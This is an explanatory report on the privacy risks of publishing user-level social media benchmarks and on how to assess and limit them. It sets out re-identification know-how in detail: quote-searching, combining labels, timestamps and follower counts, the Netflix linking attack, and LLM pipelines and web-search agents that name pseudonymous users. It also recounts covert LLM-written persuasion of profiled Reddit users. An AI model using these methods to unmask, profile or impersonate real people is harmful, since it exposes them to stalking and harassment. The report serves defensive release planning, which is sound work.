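# Releasing benchmarks that model individual social media users: risks and access controls

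## Benchmarks that model individual social media users

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. In a user-level benchmark, each item belongs to one social media account, and the score measures how well a model recognises, imitates or profiles that account's owner. The models are usually large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Several research groups published such benchmarks in 2025 and 2026, using posts from X (formerly Twitter), Reddit, Telegram and other platforms.

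Each answer in a user-level benchmark is something a particular person wrote or a fact about that person, so publishing the benchmark also publishes a small file on each user. Researchers have good reasons to want these files, but they would also be useful to people who want to unmask or impersonate the users.

### One item, step by step

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, set a task they call conditioned comment prediction: given a user's earlier replies, predict what the user will reply to a new post. They build and score an item on X like this:

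1. They collect one user's replies, each paired with the post it answers. They drop users with fewer than four pairs and keep at most the last 30.
2. They set the user's last reply aside as the answer.
3. They give the model the remaining pairs, between 3 and 29 of them. In some runs the model also gets a short biography, which another LLM wrote from the same replies and which covers demographics, language, worldview and behaviour.
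4. The model reads the post that the user's last reply answered, and writes a reply of its own.
5. A program compares the model's reply with the real one.

The comparison covers shared words, length and meaning. To compare meaning, a separate model turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance between two lists a and b is 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which ranges from 0 to 2. A lower distance indicates more similar meaning.

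In one example, somebody on X complained about a meeting that could have been an email, and the user replied that this was the story of their life. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, replied that it was annoying, at a distance of 0.22 from the user's reply. After training on the replies of 3,800 other users, the same model told the poster to be grateful for having a job, at a distance of 0.58, although training did help on average in English. The untrained model also came closer when given a user's real replies (0.428) than when given only the biography (0.513). This complicates a release, because the raw posts are probably the field that anyone planning one would most like to leave out.

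In *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the model sees a person's history and a new message, then picks the person's real reply from four candidates, so random guessing scores 25%. In another version, the model writes the reply itself and a second LLM grades it from 1 to 5.

### The three tasks and their uses

*Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) includes three tasks on Twitter data, and most user-level benchmarks use a version of one of them.

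**Authorship verification** means deciding whether a given person wrote a given text. The model gets a user's bio (the short self-description on the profile) and 20 of the user's older posts. It then sees 40 newer posts one at a time and judges whether the user wrote each one. Twenty are the user's own, and 20 come from other people who posted in the same period. Those people can be random strangers, people who write about similar topics, or accounts that follow the user or that the user follows. Changing the type of other people moved accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average, while changing the target users moved it by about 6. GPT-4 got about 85% of the posts right overall. Forensic examiners and plagiarism investigators want this ability.

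**Post generation** means writing new posts that the user might have written. The model is given 50 of the user's posts, their bio, and their follower and following counts, and writes ten posts. There is no single right answer, so Davoudi and colleagues compare the ten with the 50 real posts the model was given and with 50 more that it was not. One of their measures finds the real post most similar to each generated post and averages those similarities. The score is (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ Mᵢⱼ, where n is the number of generated posts and Mᵢⱼ is the similarity between generated post i and real post j. A high score means that, on average, each generated post closely resembles something the user wrote.

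**Attribute inference** means guessing facts a user has not stated, such as occupation, from the user's posts. From 50 posts, the model assigns the user to one of 25 interest categories, one of 18 broad occupational groups and one of 38 narrower ones. The interest categories come from a taxonomy that the online advertising industry uses, which suggests that advertisers may be among the customers for such models.

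The most common reason to imitate individual users is to build a personal assistant that writes as its owner would. Du and colleagues call this a "digital twin" and also list healthcare and marketing among its uses. Social scientists want to fill a simulated platform with LLM-driven users and watch how misinformation or polarisation spreads, without experimenting on real people. In *BluePrint*, Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues (2025) argue that data of this kind helps researchers detect and counter election disinformation written by LLMs. Building a detector requires realistic fakes, which someone has to generate.

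### Dual use

All three tasks are dual use, meaning they can serve both legitimate research and harm. For example, a forensic examiner may use authorship verification to check whether one person wrote two threatening messages, and a stalker may use it to check whether a former colleague runs a certain anonymous account. The computation is the same in both cases, so a more accurate model helps the stalker as well as the examiner.

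Two harms matter most for a release:

- **Deanonymisation** is linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real identity, or to another account of the same person. A pseudonymous account is one with a lasting username that does not state its owner's real identity. The owner has usually built up years of posts under that name, so there is plenty of text to match.
- **Impersonation** is producing text meant to pass as a particular real person's. It threatens people who post under their own names at least as much as people who do not.

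Of the groups named so far, Schwager and colleagues discuss the second harm most openly. Their fine-tuned models did well with only five to ten examples of a user's replies, and they conclude that an impersonator can scrape an account's public history instead of breaking into the account. They add that the people whose replies they used never explicitly consented to being imitated. The point about scraping also supports release, since an impersonator who can scrape an account has less need of a benchmark that contains it. This argument is much weaker when the user has since deleted the posts or closed the account.

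Cost is not much of an obstacle either. Davoudi and colleagues estimate that all their LLM experiments, which used models from 2024 and earlier, cost about $220.

### The main benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The table also covers Humanual and BluePrint. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, assembled Humanual from the widest range of sources: comments on BBC and CNN videos, Amazon book reviews, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, comments on political blogs, chatbot logs, and emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. BluePrint covers political talk on Bluesky in March 2025, ahead of the Canadian federal election. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues sort the users into groups and test whether a model behaves like a group, so BluePrint is not strictly a user-level benchmark. The table includes it as the main alternative to modelling individuals.

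| Benchmark | Platform | Users | Data held | Individuals or clusters | Stated release terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davoudi and colleagues | Twitter/X | 123,829, with a core of 383 | Posts, bio, follower and following counts, verified status, weekly follow network; occupation and interest labels for the core | Individuals | Code and data public on publication; no access controls |
| TwinVoice (Du and colleagues) | Chinese microblog, Telegram, novels | 4,500 real users, plus about 50 fictional characters | Past posts or messages, a new message, the real reply | Individuals | Link to a Hugging Face dataset; research licence promised for code, prompts and scripts; profiling prohibited |
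| BluePrint (Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues) | Bluesky | 236,331 | Post text, actions such as likes and follows, order of posting, scrambled user ID | Clusters (2, 25, 100 or 1,000) | Research-only licence in the paper; login and MIT licence on the download page |
| Humanual (Wu and colleagues) | YouTube, Amazon, Reddit, Medium, chatbot logs, Enron email | About 26,000 | LLM-written profile (except for chatbot logs), context, real response, timestamps, post IDs, user IDs | Individuals | Samples on a website; data described as de-identified |
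| Conditioned comment prediction (Schwager and colleagues) | X (English, German), RTL news site (Luxembourgish) | 13,350 | Up to 30 replies with the posts they answer, LLM-written biography | Individuals | None in the main text |

The release terms of these benchmarks are looser and less consistent than their privacy language. *BluePrint* is the clearest example because it was prepared with more care than most, with handles, contact details and exact times removed before release. The paper says the data will be released under a responsible-use licence that restricts it to research. In November 2025, however, the dataset card on Hugging Face, a site where many researchers share AI data, listed the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse and redistribute the material, including commercially. Users had to log in, share their contact details and accept terms before downloading the files, but the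 licence they received had none of the promised restrictions.

Du and colleagues prohibit the use of TwinVoice for profiling people, and they promise a research licence for "our code, prompts, and evaluation scripts" once a venue accepts the paper. It has now been accepted, since the ACL Anthology page of co-author Songming He lists it in the Findings of ACL 2026. But the promise does not mention the posts and messages. For those, Du and colleagues say that the source datasets were already public under their original licences and that they removed personally identifiable information "where applicable". This may not reassure Telegram users whose channel messages from years ago are in the data.

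Wu and colleagues state that all user data in Humanual is de-identified, but they list post IDs, user IDs and timestamps among the fields, and their profiles quote users' own words as evidence. If the post IDs are the platforms' own, each one leads to a public page showing the author's username, and the data would not be meaningfully de-identified. Even if the team replaced the IDs with new codes, a search engine can often find the quotations.

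### What Davoudi and colleagues plan to release

The Twitter benchmark is a useful case because it holds a lot of data about each user and has a short release plan. Davoudi and colleagues took most of the data from an earlier research dataset, with its creators' permission. That dataset tracks 123,829 users over 15 weeks and holds about 1.2 million new posts a week, profile details, mentions, and weekly snapshots of who follows whom, with about 2.9 million ties in all.

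They chose 383 accounts from this pool for post generation and attribute inference. Each is verified, has more than 500 followers, follows more than 100 accounts, has a bio longer than 20 characters, and posted at least 200 original tweets between 2018 and 2020. Two authors read the profiles and past tweets and labelled each user's occupation and interests, and a third settled disagreements. For 50 of these accounts, the team used X's official interface to collect tweets from January 2024 onwards, so that the models could not have been trained on them.

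The main risk depends on how the users were selected. Twitter in those years mainly verified accounts of public interest whose identity it had confirmed, so the 383 face little risk of being unmasked, and impersonation is the more serious concern. Davoudi and colleagues accept that this group leans towards public-facing accounts. The risks are nearly reversed for the rest of the 123,829, because authorship verification also draws on random and less active users, many of whom may be pseudonymous.

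Davoudi and colleagues write that the code and data are in the supplementary material and will become public when the paper is published. They do not specify whether "data" means the 383 accounts, the samples for authorship verification or the whole pool. They report having permission to use the original dataset in their study, but this may or may not cover sharing it. They mention consent only for their small user study, whose participants agreed to the publication of their own tweets and the LLM's imitations.

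Davoudi and colleagues discuss the risks only in the last two sentences of their conclusion, where they name impersonation and privacy-sensitive profiling and add that the work is for "benchmarking, not unsafeguarded deployment". They don't specify who may have the data, on what terms, or how a user could ask for removal. The appendix already reprints one user's bio and several posts word for word, along with that user's occupation.

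This means readers cannot tell from the paper whether the team considered the risk of harm from the release, and anyone who wanted to assess that risk would have to start from scratch. It does not show that the release would do harm, since most of the posts were public and verified users with large followings expect an audience.

### The order of decisions

Someone who has built a user-level benchmark, or who has to judge one that is already out, can take the decisions in this order:

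1. List every field in a user's record and work out what it reveals, both alone and in combination with the others.
2. Try to deanonymise the accounts, or a sample of them.
3. Test whether the data helps someone impersonate a user.
4. Estimate the marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could do without it.
5. Check the law and the platform's rules.
6. Alter the data to lower the risk, then repeat steps 2 and 3 on the altered version.
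7. Choose an access level. The options run from open download, through gated access, to hosted evaluation, in which researchers submit a model and get back a score without ever receiving the test data.
8. Write the terms of use, and set up a way to handle deletion requests and withdrawal.

The tests come before the alterations because a releaser needs a baseline to tell whether the changes worked. Step 5 could reasonably go first, since a platform rule against redistribution may quickly settle whether the data can be released. It comes later here because many of the legal answers depend on what the data reveals. If the benchmark is already public, step 8 is the most urgent, since people may keep downloading copies that a later withdrawal won't remove.

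## What each field of a user's record reveals

A record in a user-level benchmark can hold six kinds of field: an account identifier, verbatim posts, a bio, timestamps, follower counts and ties, and labels that the researchers added. Some of these directly identify the account. The rest are **micro-data**, small facts about one person, such as a home state or a writing habit, that together can identify them. Micro-data is easier to overlook because each fact looks harmless when a releaser checks the columns one at a time.

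### Account identifiers

A username leads to everything an account shows in public, and models with web access can now read that content. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave such models only X usernames and asked for each user's age, gender, socioeconomic status and politics. They used 1,384 real users who had reported those facts in a 2018 survey, plus 48 dummy accounts built to fit chosen profiles, 27 of which remained after X suspended the rest. The models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, fetched the account content and inferred these traits with moderate to high accuracy. These models never refused in the team's access checks.

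Most teams remove usernames before a release, but post IDs sometimes stay in. For *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026) needed Reddit posts by people of known age and gender. They used RedDust, an older dataset that contains only post IDs and labels, and recovered the text of 7,745 posts with a standard tool for Reddit's official interface. A post ID therefore gives access to both the text and the username for as long as the post is up. Releasing IDs is still better than releasing text in one respect, because an ID stops working when the author deletes the post. Some of the RedDust posts were already gone.

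Replacing the username with a random code hides the name but still groups one person's posts together. A user-level benchmark needs that grouping, and nearly everything described below depends on it.

### Verbatim posts

Removing the username does not hide who wrote a verbatim post, because anyone can search for the text and find the original page, which shows the username. Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Don't quote me*. Of 112 health papers from 2015 and 2016 that studied Twitter, 81 quoted at least one tweet, and searching for the quotations led to an account holder in 68 of those 81 (84%). Only one paper reported getting consent to disclose identifying information.

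That 84% is a share of papers, and one traceable tweet was enough to count. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, counted individual quotations. Three of the research reports in the study quoted Reddit users verbatim without their usernames. Reagle searched for phrases of more than ten words on Google, Reddit and a separate Reddit index, usually looking no further than the first 20 results, and found 38 of 41 sources. Rewording helped only somewhat: Reagle still found at least one source in 11 of 19 reports that claimed to reword. (Rewording comes up again under altering the data.)

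One of the three verbatim reports argued that its quotations were safe because Reddit users go by pseudonyms. Reagle replies that people can be harassed, or have to abandon a name they have used for years, without anyone learning who they are.

A benchmark exposes users more than a paper does, because it holds dozens of whole posts per user, and tracing one of them identifies the author of the rest. If a search could trace only one post in ten, and the chances were independent, a record of 30 posts would contain at least one traceable post 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). In practice the chances are not quite independent, since closing an account may remove all its posts at once.

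A person's posts can also reveal their accounts on other platforms. *Finding Nemo* (2012) describes a method that takes up to 100 of a person's latest tweets, cuts each to 75 characters, and searches for Facebook users who posted the same text. It relies on people sharing one post on several sites, and a human still has to check the candidates. This could be enough to identify a pseudonymous X user who has a Facebook page under their real name.

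*Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data* found that, of 76 health studies that quoted users' posts, 52 used only verbatim quotes. Of those 52, 17 reported steps to de-identify the users. Those steps consisted of removing names and personal details, which doesn't stop anyone from finding the posts by searching for the quoted text.

A search engine fails if the post is gone and no archive kept it. But the newest models can sometimes name an author without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one recent Reddit comment at a time, with no web access, candidate list or writing samples, and asked for the username. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, got 31% right. The comments were newer than its training data, so it presumably drew on what it had absorbed of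 the authors' older writing. The results by activity fit that explanation:

| Author's posts and comments in that subreddit over the past year | Comments with the right username |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1 to 50 | 13% |
| More than 500 | 69% |

Occasional posters are therefore still fairly safe from this method when an attacker has only one comment. A benchmark record contains many more, and the next section uses deanonymisation tests to examine how much they help the attacker.

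### Bios

A bio is in the user's own words, so the same search works on it. It may also state outright what an attacker would otherwise have to guess, such as an employer or a town. This happened on a small scale in a study by Yu and colleagues, in which people spent at least five minutes on a mock social network and GPT-4o then wrote a report on each participant's likely age, gender, region and personality. Participants rated the guesses about region as more accurate than those about age, although region had been much harder to infer in other studies. The explanation was that some participants had filled in the location field.

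When Alizadeh and colleagues removed parts of the profiles from their dummy accounts, they found that the models had relied on first and last names and profile pictures to guess gender and politics.

Some benchmarks hold an LLM-written biography instead. A search engine won't find that text unless it quotes the user, but the biography already contains much of what a profiler would otherwise have to work out from the user's posts.

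### Labels, and how to count what they reveal

Labels such as "works in healthcare" or "interested in sports" each fit thousands of people, but a combination of them can identify one person. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated around 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth, which people routinely give out, were enough to single out 87% of Americans.

Identifying information is usually measured in bits. One bit halves the number of candidates, so singling out one person among N takes log₂ N bits. The benchmark of Davoudi and colleagues draws on a pool of 123,829 Twitter users, so singling out one of them takes about 16.9 bits.

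An attacker who knows a user's occupation, as one of the 38 narrower groups, and interest, as one of the 25 categories, has at most log₂(38 × 25) ≈ 9.9 bits of information. That leaves 123,829 / 950 ≈ 130 candidates on average, so the attacker is still 7.0 bits short of identifying the user.

The number of candidates can be far from the average because users are unevenly spread across labels. A common pair of labels might leave thousands of candidates and a rare pair only one, so people with unusual traits are the most exposed. *Ethical and legal considerations in social media research for health technology assessment* makes this point about rare diseases, where only a few patients are active online and each may have a unique combination of characteristics.

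The example also understates the risk in one respect. Davoudi and colleagues labelled only their 383 core users and published the rules for choosing them, so anyone with the full pool could apply the same rules and recover roughly the same 383 people. Verified status alone cuts the pool to 3,829. Singling out one person among 383 takes only 8.6 bits, less than the labels can supply. If the 383 were spread at random across the 950 combinations, about two-thirds of them would have a combination to themselves. The real share is probably lower, because occupations and interests are correlated.

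This hardly matters for verified public figures, but in an equally large labelled set of pseudonymous users, the labels would be almost as identifying as names.

### Exact timestamps

In the full pool, a single timestamp supplies the missing 7 bits. The 123,829 users post about 1,176,000 new tweets a week, or 1.9 per second. An attacker who knows the exact second of one post, and can look up what else was posted then, has about two other tweets to rule out. The chance that either came from a user with the same two labels is about 1 in 500.

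Rounding the time helps less than one might expect:

| Precision of the timestamp | Other tweets in the pool in that window | Other users left who also share both labels, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 2 | 0.002 |
| Minute | 117 | 0.12 |
| Hour | 7,000 | 7 |
| Day | 168,000 | Fewer than 100 |

These figures assume that people tweet evenly around the clock. At busy hours, the real numbers would be a few times higher.

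Rounding post times to the hour offers little protection when a record holds many posts. The average user in the pool tweets 9.5 times a week, and so is active in about 5.5% of hours. If everyone tweeted at that rate, about one other user (123,829 × 0.055⁴) would happen to have posted in the same four hours as the target. A fifth post would usually rule that person out, and the attacker would not need the labels. Some users tweet far more than average and are harder to rule out, so in practice the attacker would need more than five posts, but a record may hold 50.

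In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people and found that four points, each giving only the hour and the nearest antenna, were enough to single out 95% of them. In 2015, they found that four purchases singled out 90% of 1.1 million people in credit card records.

A run of timestamps also shows when a user is usually asleep, which suggests a time zone.

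### Follower counts and ties

An exact follower count is almost a unique identifier for a large account. Users in Davoudi and colleagues' pool have 150 followers on average, so at most 1.5% can have 10,000 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 150. Among the 130 candidates left by the labels, that is about two people at most, and their exact counts will almost certainly differ.

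The follower count is much less useful for identifying small accounts, because many people share the same low number, such as 40. Over all users, a whole number with a mean of 150 can carry at most 8.7 bits on average. That would cover the missing 7.0 bits only if the counts were spread out as widely as the mean allows, and follower counts normally cluster at the low end. Adding the exact following count would further reduce the number of candidates. Both counts change over time, so the attacker needs a snapshot from about the same date, and Davoudi and colleagues' pool contains weekly ones.

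Ties reveal more than counts, because hardly any two people have the same set of connections. Reagle recounts two well-known cases. In one, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov compared a Twitter follow network, stripped of names, with the network on the photo site Flickr. They re-identified a third of the users who had accounts on both, with an error rate of 12%. The other is "Tastes, Ties, and Time", a supposedly anonymous dataset of students' Facebook profiles. Once outsiders had worked out the university and the year group, some students stood out, for instance as the only person from a particular country.

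Yu and colleagues suggest that likes and follows also make it easier to infer a user's attributes, but their evidence is weak. GPT-4o correctly guessed gender for 78% of their participants and age band for 43%, compared with 76% and 41% in an earlier trial that used single Reddit posts and different people. Its guesses were worse for participants who had liked posts in bulk.

### What a model can infer from the rest

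Dropping the label column removes less information than it seems to, because a model can often infer the labels from the posts. In the attribute inference task of Davoudi and colleagues, the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the interest category right for 76% of users, the broad occupational group for 78% and the narrower one for 62%. This ability is not entirely new, since BART, a language model from 2019, reached 70% on the broad groups after seeing a few examples. The 383 verified users presumably tweet about their work more than most people do, so the figures may be lower for ordinary users.

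*Beyond Memorization* (2024), by Robin Staab and colleagues, drew attention to the problem. They gave LLMs the comments of real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was correct up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators.

In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) studied which posts reveal users' personal attributes. Their system uses GPT-4o to turn each user's history into a network of facts, each linked to the post it came from, then infers attributes from the network and cites the posts it used. On 208 real Reddit users with 93,591 comments in total, it was right about age for 81% and sex for 88%, counting an age range as right if it contained the true age. A simpler method based on Staab's, which reads the whole history at once, was more accurate, at 92% overall, but it does not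 trace each guess to particular posts.

The cited posts made up a median of only 2.6% of a user's history for age and 3.1% for sex. When Khan and colleagues gave a model only those posts, it still inferred the attribute correctly 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts by the same user. Two releases with equally many posts per user can therefore differ a great deal in what they expose. The risky posts may also be few enough for the releaser to find and remove.

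An attacker may not need an LLM to infer personal attributes. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that simple classifiers, such as logistic regression, can often guess Reddit users' gender, country and personality type better than chance. Their performance depends heavily on the subreddit.

All the LLM figures on attributes come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are probably too low for current models. There is no direct measurement of this, but LLMs have quickly improved at the harder task of naming Reddit users. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could identify the username behind 17% of comments, and Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, reached 31%.

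### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich used inferred attributes to try to persuade the people they had profiled. Over about four months ending in early 2025, their accounts posted more than 1,700 LLM-written comments, without telling anyone, on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. For some of the comments, one LLM guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their history, and another wrote an argument to suit that person.

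The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They said that the university's ethics commission had approved a version with arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the commission again. Reddit condemned the study.

In the team's draft, posters said a personalised comment had changed their view about 18% of the time. The figure was about 17% for comments written without personal information, and the human baseline was around 3%. So the LLMs were persuasive, but the profiles seem to have added very little. The team decided not to publish the results, and the posters learned only from the moderators that a model had processed their posting histories.

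## Testing whether the accounts can be deanonymised

A releaser can find out how exposed the users are by attacking the data before anyone else does. In a linking attack, the attacker takes records from one collection, such as a benchmark, and looks for the same people in another, such as a site where members use their real names. If the benchmark contains verbatim posts that are still online, an attacker can already find the account with a search engine. The attack that matters then is linking that account to a real name or to another account of the same person.

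An attack's **precision** is the share of its guesses that are right, and its **recall** is the share of all targets that it correctly identifies. An attacker who names people only when the evidence is strong gets higher precision but lower recall, so researchers usually fix the precision and report the recall. For example, "45% recall at 99% precision" means that the attack correctly identified 45% of the targets and that one in 100 of its guesses was wrong.

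### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. To help contestants, it published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names. Netflix told subscribers that they probably couldn't reliably identify even their own ratings, because it had released only a small sample and altered some of the data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. The attacker in their study knows a few things about a subscriber, such as roughly when the person watched certain films and how they rated them. The attack goes like this:

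1. Score every record by how well its ratings and dates fit what the attacker knows. Each film has a weight of 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated it, so an obscure film counts for more than a hit.
2. Name the record with the highest score if it beats the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations. Otherwise, report no match.

An attacker could single out 99% of records with eight ratings, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings were enough for 68% of records if the dates were right to within three days. Narayanan and Shmatikov also found the records of some known users by comparing the data with public reviews on the film site IMDb, and those records hinted at the users' political views.

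Netflix had published records for only about one subscriber in eight, so the attack could have matched someone who wasn't in the data to a stranger's record. To check for this, Narayanan and Shmatikov reran the attack after deleting the target's record. The attack usually found the record when it was present and found no match when it had been deleted. Anyone testing a release can run the same check.

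AI agents can now repeat the attack from plain-language instructions. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents two noisy ratings and a pool of 1,000 Netflix records. OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time. The 2008 method managed 56% with a strict limit on date errors and 60% with a looser one. The 60% is the fairer comparison, because Ko and colleagues had shifted the dates by up to 21 days and only the looser limit covered that. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did worse than the old method, at 53%. With eight ratings, both models and the old method scored 97% or more. So when the data is already in a tidy table, LLMs mostly save the attacker some skilled work. The gain is much larger on ordinary posts, which the 2008 method can't process.

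### The four stages of an LLM attack

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, rebuilt the Netflix attack for free text. Their version has four stages:

1. **Extract.** An LLM reads a person's posts and summarises the micro-data in them, such as a city, a job, hobbies and strong opinions.
2. **Search.** A program turns every summary into an embedding and finds the candidates whose embeddings lie closest to the target's. This is cheap, and it cuts tens of thousands of candidates to a shortlist of 15 or 100.
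3. **Reason.** An LLM compares the shortlist with the target and picks the likeliest candidate. In some experiments it could also pick nobody, and a stronger model then checked the pick.
4. **Calibrate.** The attack gives each proposed match a confidence score and drops those below a threshold. Moving the threshold trades recall for precision.

For the last stage, the team either asked the LLM for a confidence score or ran a tournament. In the tournament, an LLM sees two proposed matches at a time and judges which is more plausible. After 15 rounds, the results rank all the matches. A stalker looking for one person can't use the tournament because it needs many targets to compare, but a user-level benchmark with thousands of users would supply those targets.

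### Getting ground truth without exposing anyone

Scoring a deanonymisation test requires knowing who owns each account. For a truly pseudonymous account, only the owner may know this, and finding it out would do the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Lermen and colleagues avoided this problem in two ways.

One way to test this is to find people who have linked their own accounts. Some users of Hacker News, a technology forum, put a link to their LinkedIn page in their bio. The team had an LLM remove names, links, handles and other direct identifiers, then tested whether the attack could match the accounts again.

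The other method is to split one person's history into two parts, by time or topic, and treat them as separate accounts. This works for any user with enough posts and would suit a releaser well. A releaser who collected 200 posts per user and plans to publish 50 can test whether those 50 can be linked to the other 150.

Both designs probably overstate recall. People who publish their LinkedIn address are not trying to stay anonymous, and may reveal more in their posts than people who are. The paper acknowledges this problem, which a reader also raised under the team's post on the forum LessWrong, *Large scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, asking for a more adversarial test. Two halves of one account are also more alike than a person's main and secret accounts.

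Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to real attacks, since a careful attacker has no reason to guess more wildly about ordinary people. Wen and Li (2026) provide some support for this in *AgentDoxx*, which gets its ground truth in a third way. They took 822 people who had identified themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, had an LLM write a fictional interview around public facts about each, and then asked 15 configurations of AI models to name the person.

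Professors were the easiest to name, with an average recall of 51% among high-confidence guesses, 90% of which were right. For actors, recall was 6% and precision 48%. Both groups therefore had about six wrong names per 100 interviews, but precision was nearly halved for actors because there were far fewer right guesses. A releaser shouldn't assume that the precision from an easy test group will hold for the rest of the users.

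### Results on Hacker News and Reddit

Lermen and colleagues ran three experiments with the four-stage attack. The classical method is their adaptation of the Netflix attack.

| Experiment | Targets | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Classical method at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
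| Film fans across Reddit communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit histories split by time | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

**Hacker News.** This attack starts with a named person and tries to find their forum account, as a stalker would. Most of the recall at high precision came from the reasoning stage, since search alone reached only 4.4% recall at 99% precision. The classical method did so badly partly because it is poorly suited to the task, since it had to reduce each person to a list of 332 possible attributes, such as programming languages and employers.

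The 45.1% recall at 99% precision is uncertain because it is based on only four or five wrong guesses, against about 445 correct ones. One or two errors can therefore move the threshold a lot. A separate analysis in the paper, with the same number of candidates, found 33.0% recall at the same precision. Recall at 90% precision is the safer figure to use, since the two analyses differ there by only about one percentage point (54.2% and 55.2%).

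**Film communities.** Here the attack knew only which films people had discussed, roughly when, and how much they seemed to like them. One profile came from Reddit's largest film forum and the other from five smaller ones. Recall depended heavily on how many films a user had mentioned in both places:

| Films in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
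| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

This suggests that publishing fewer posts per user can lower the risk a good deal, and that an average over all users hides the higher risk to the most exposed people.

The team split each user's history in two and discarded a year of comments between the halves so that the attack couldn't rely on both discussing the same news. Each half had at least 100 comments. Search put the right candidate first for about 60% of users and in the top 15 for about 80%. The tournament helped most at high precision, where it raised recall from 20.3% to 38.4%. Many benchmark records are shorter than these profiles (Schwager and colleagues keep at most 30 replies per user), so the same attack would probably identify fewer benchmark users.

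### An agent with web search

Lermen and colleagues also tested an attack that doesn't need a list of candidates. They gave an AI agent a summary of each of 338 Hacker News users, without direct identifiers, and let it search the web for the person. It named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, which is 67% recall at 90% precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The team cautions that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. In their two smaller tests on Reddit, the result depended a lot on the group. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics, at 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice about software jobs, at 90% precision. Many in the second group had discussed only general software topics, without mentioning an employer or project.

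The agent's results came as a single point, with no threshold to adjust. Wen and Li found that a model's own confidence label can serve as a threshold. For the six strongest configurations with web search, keeping only the guesses labelled "high" or "very high" raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. The labels mean different things in different models. Guesses that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled "very high" were correct 97% of the time, but those it labelled "high" were correct only 44% of the time.

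### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

Researchers have also tried to deanonymise a real dataset. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they use AI. Anthropic had redacted some details.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, got early results within a day. An LLM picked out 24 scientists who had discussed a published work, and a second model searched the web for that work. It rated seven matches as "very high" confidence. Li compared each transcript with the publication on details such as methods, timelines and team composition, and accepted six matches. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

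Later papers describe these as six re-identified scientists, which is slightly too strong. Li matched six transcripts to publications. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author, but a match to a paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities to those authors.

Three more studies have attacked the same data:

- Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11, and they judged 9 of those to be right. In the other two cases, the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile.
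- Ko and colleagues counted six scientists. They can't tell whether these are the same six, because neither team has disclosed the names.
- Li later returned to the data with a co-author. Wen and Li covered all 1,250 interviews and counted 43 matches (3.4%). For a match to count, the same person had to come up in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two.

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many of these matches are correct, because there is no public list of participants to check against. The human checks were careful, but they were judgements about whether the details fit. Repeated runs help to remove flukes, but a model could name the same wrong person every time. The counts can't give a success rate either because, as Ko and colleagues point out, such cases show that linking happens but not how often. The true number could also be higher than 43, since that attack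 relied mainly on a small model, GPT-5.4-mini.

The day after the dataset's release, Li sent Anthropic some matches to verify and suggested taking the dataset down and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the consent on the dataset's page, and had done nothing further by 8 January 2026. A spokesperson repeated the point about consent in Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), and said that Anthropic follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where people expect anonymity.

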